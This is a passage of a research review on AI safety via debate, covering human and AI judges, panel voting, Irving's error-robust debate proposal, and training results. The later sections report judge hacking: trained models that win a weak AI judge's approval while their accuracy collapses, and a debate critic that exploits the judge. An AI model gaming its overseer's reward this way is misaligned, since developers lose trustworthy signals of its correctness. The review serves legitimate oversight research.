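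This fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly in every subject, and a person knows the answers to 20 percent of them. She will be right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 percent of the time, which is better than the model, although she catches no errors outside her own knowledge. The benefit disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can.

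The number of messages isn't conclusive evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often whatever strategy they used. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in questions about long stories that people had no time to read. That is consistent with their explanation, since nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

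Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried AI models in their place. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched each human judge's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other characteristics. After debates in which the debaters knew the persona, these AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced models.

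The personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. Its verdicts matched theirs 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5 and 70.1 percent would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their errors were unrelated. An AI judge told to be sceptical may still know the facts from its training, which a sceptical person may not.

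Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to AI judges, with less encouraging results. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when it was told to hold the true general belief, but lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was told to hold the false one. The same debates therefore moved it further towards whichever belief it had been given. Debate did help Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was given the false belief, raising its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

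These figures may reflect how models follow instructions more than how beliefs change. The instructions asked the AI judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that gave more weight to the first instruction would appear resistant to persuasion.

When judges were not assigned beliefs, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. One explanation is that judges need a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found such a threshold for AI judges in tests on code and logic. Carro's AI judges also probably knew many of the facts already, so debate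 may have offered them less new information than it would offer human judges.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro's human judges were most accurate when their verdicts were combined. Debate raised the accuracy of groups from 43.1 to 62.5 percent with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence.

Voting helps here because debate moved the average judge from below 50 percent to above it. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

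3p² − 2p³

For p = 41.3 percent, this gives 37 percent, so a vote before the debate makes the result worse. For p = 57.6 percent, it gives 61 percent. A larger panel would move both results further from 50 percent.

Weighting by confidence probably worked because the verdicts judges were more confident in after a debate were more often correct. Of the human verdicts Carro and colleagues pooled for this test, 61.3 percent were correct. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. Relying on confidence would be risky for sugar, where believers may be as sure of themselves as sceptics.

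The voting results are also preliminary, because the researchers didn't recruit new groups to vote but tried several ways of combining verdicts they had already collected. Discussing a debate with one another made no difference to judges' accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

Panels of AI judges gain much less because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from a set of five AI judges, and the best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one AI judge had scored 83 answers wrongly with high confidence, and the median score from a panel of three language models was the same wrong score on 82 of them. The researchers selected confident errors, so the judges may share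 other errors less often.

Voting also did not significantly improve the accuracy of Carro's AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion could do harm when all the members were copies of one model. In three-member panels, a judge who was right but in the minority gave up the correct answer after a debate 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who was wrong and in the minority accepted the correct answer only 17.7 percent of the time.

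In panels made up of different models, the minority gave way more often when it was wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those panels also had more varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped. For human judges, the variety that matters would be in what they believe about the question, since people from ten different professions could all believe in the sugar effect.

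### What the judges thought they had read

Rahman, Recchia and Carro all measured verdicts and confidence. None asked judges to report what the debaters had argued, so their results can't separate projection from belief bias.

A judge who still votes for the sugar effect after a debate may have misread an argument, credited her side with evidence it never gave, or understood everything and voted for the answer she preferred. She was asked to decide what was true, so she may also have made an honest mistake. Her vote doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so to find belief bias, researchers would have to ask her a different question, such as which debater quoted a source accurately.

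Debate might be particularly good at correcting misreadings. A debater who sees that the judge has misread a remark can explain it, at least if the judge can ask questions, as Rahman's judges could. But an opponent can also exploit the misreading by repeating it. Researchers could find out which happens more often by asking judges a content question, like the one Wu and colleagues used, before and after the final round.

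Such a question would also help explain the gains from debate. A plainer answer might do as well as a second debater if debate works mainly by clearing up misunderstandings, but plain wording won't be enough if debate works by supplying facts the judge lacked.

### Designing for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Human judges in these experiments were still wrong about 30 to 42 percent of the time after a debate. Geoffrey Irving asks, in a 2025 proposal from UK AISI, how a debate could stay safe when people make systematic errors and nobody knows where those errors are.

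In the kind of debate he has in mind, the debaters break a large question into small ones, and people answer some of the small ones directly. Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of these questions:

P(people are wrong about x) ≤ ε, where x is a question drawn from the distribution μ

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. An ε of 0.01, for instance, means that people answer at least 99 percent of such questions correctly.

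One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Irving also lets Bob choose a set of questions and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of all questions under μ. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that holds up no matter which answers Bob replaces.

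Suppose people's shared errors about sugar fall within Bob's allowance. Then Alice can't win by relying on those errors to argue that sugar makes children hyperactive, because Bob replaces them.

Because of this protection, a statement that Alice fails to establish may still be true. If she correctly claims that trials have not found an effect, Bob can replace people's correct answers about the trials, and she loses again unless she has another argument. A commenter on the proposal worried that this would happen all the time, because the answers that matter to any one statement may be such a tiny share of the answers to all possible questions that Bob could always replace them all.

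Bob also can't list all the questions he would overrule, because the list would be far too long. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask the copy about each question as it comes up. Developers can put a random sample of questions to the copy to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

### Which questions count

An error rate means little unless one knows which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those trained debaters end up asking them, and the two sets can be very different.

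People might be wrong about only 1 percent of everyday questions, with those errors concentrated in a few subjects, including sugar. Debaters who have learned which arguments succeed might bring up these subjects constantly. If 40 of every 100 debate questions came from these subjects, and people were wrong about all 40, their error rate in debates would be 40 percent, even though their everyday error rate had not changed.

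The number of answers Bob can replace depends on the same choice. He can replace all 40 wrong answers if his allowance is 1 percent of everyday questions, but only one if it is 1 percent of the questions in the debates. The first rule protects against the errors, but it may let Bob overrule so much of the debate that Alice can hardly prove anything. The second rule lets Alice prove more, but it is safe only if people are wrong about no more than 1 percent of the questions the debaters ask, and in this example they are wrong about more than that.

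Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know how everyday questions are distributed. For both kinds of question, the claim that people are wrong at most a fraction ε of the time is still an assumption.

The same commenter asked how anyone could test it. Measuring an error rate requires comparing people's answers with the correct ones, but debate is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. Someone replied with two partial solutions. Developers could give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time, and treat their answers as a better standard. Or they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful results, then lower it slightly.

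Expert teams would catch errors that come from haste or ignorance, but not mistakes the experts share. The other method sets ε by what developers can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong, a limitation acknowledged in the reply. It might give Bob a large enough allowance, but nobody would know whether it had.

### Training against a judge's mistakes

Training can make a judge's errors matter more, because a system rewarded for convincing her will learn to use whatever convinces her. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss this problem, known as judge hacking, in a 2026 paper. According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A belief that most judges share is a systematic error of this kind.

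Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing the style of one side's arguments moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right.

The training experiments so far have used AI judges, which researchers can consult millions of times. These judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such mistakes made up at least 70 percent of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 comparisons. In training, accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one because it rewards the model for being wrong.

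In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, with an AI judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller of two models over 150 training steps with four of the judges. The second column gives the chance that, before training, the judge rated a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one.

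| Judge | Ability to tell right from wrong | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the two weakest judges, the model ended up getting almost every answer wrong, yet the judges approved all of them. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the same model's accuracy stayed at about 32 percent, so the judges' rewards caused the large drops. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges were generally fooled less. But even the best judge in the table came to accept more answers without the model becoming more accurate.

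Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder mathematics problems, with the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers for much longer.

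Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. Training on verified answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important than the higher peak, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to restrict its replies to keep the contest balanced, but they acknowledge that these limits can also stop a critic from properly explaining a real flaw. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking when the players are unrestricted.

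An opponent can help only if the judge can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out. A weak judge of mathematics may follow a correction that she couldn't have found herself. But a judge who is 99 percent sure about sugar may understand the correction and still vote against it, in which case the opponent gets no reward for being right. Nobody seems to have trained debaters on the verdicts of people with known beliefs, so how often this would happen is unknown.

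Kenton and Wang could see accuracy falling because mathematics problems have known answers. In a summary for general readers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what people want from AI systems can't be checked this way, even in programming, where code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. On a question like the one about sugar, a developer who didn't have the trials would see only the judges' approval rising.
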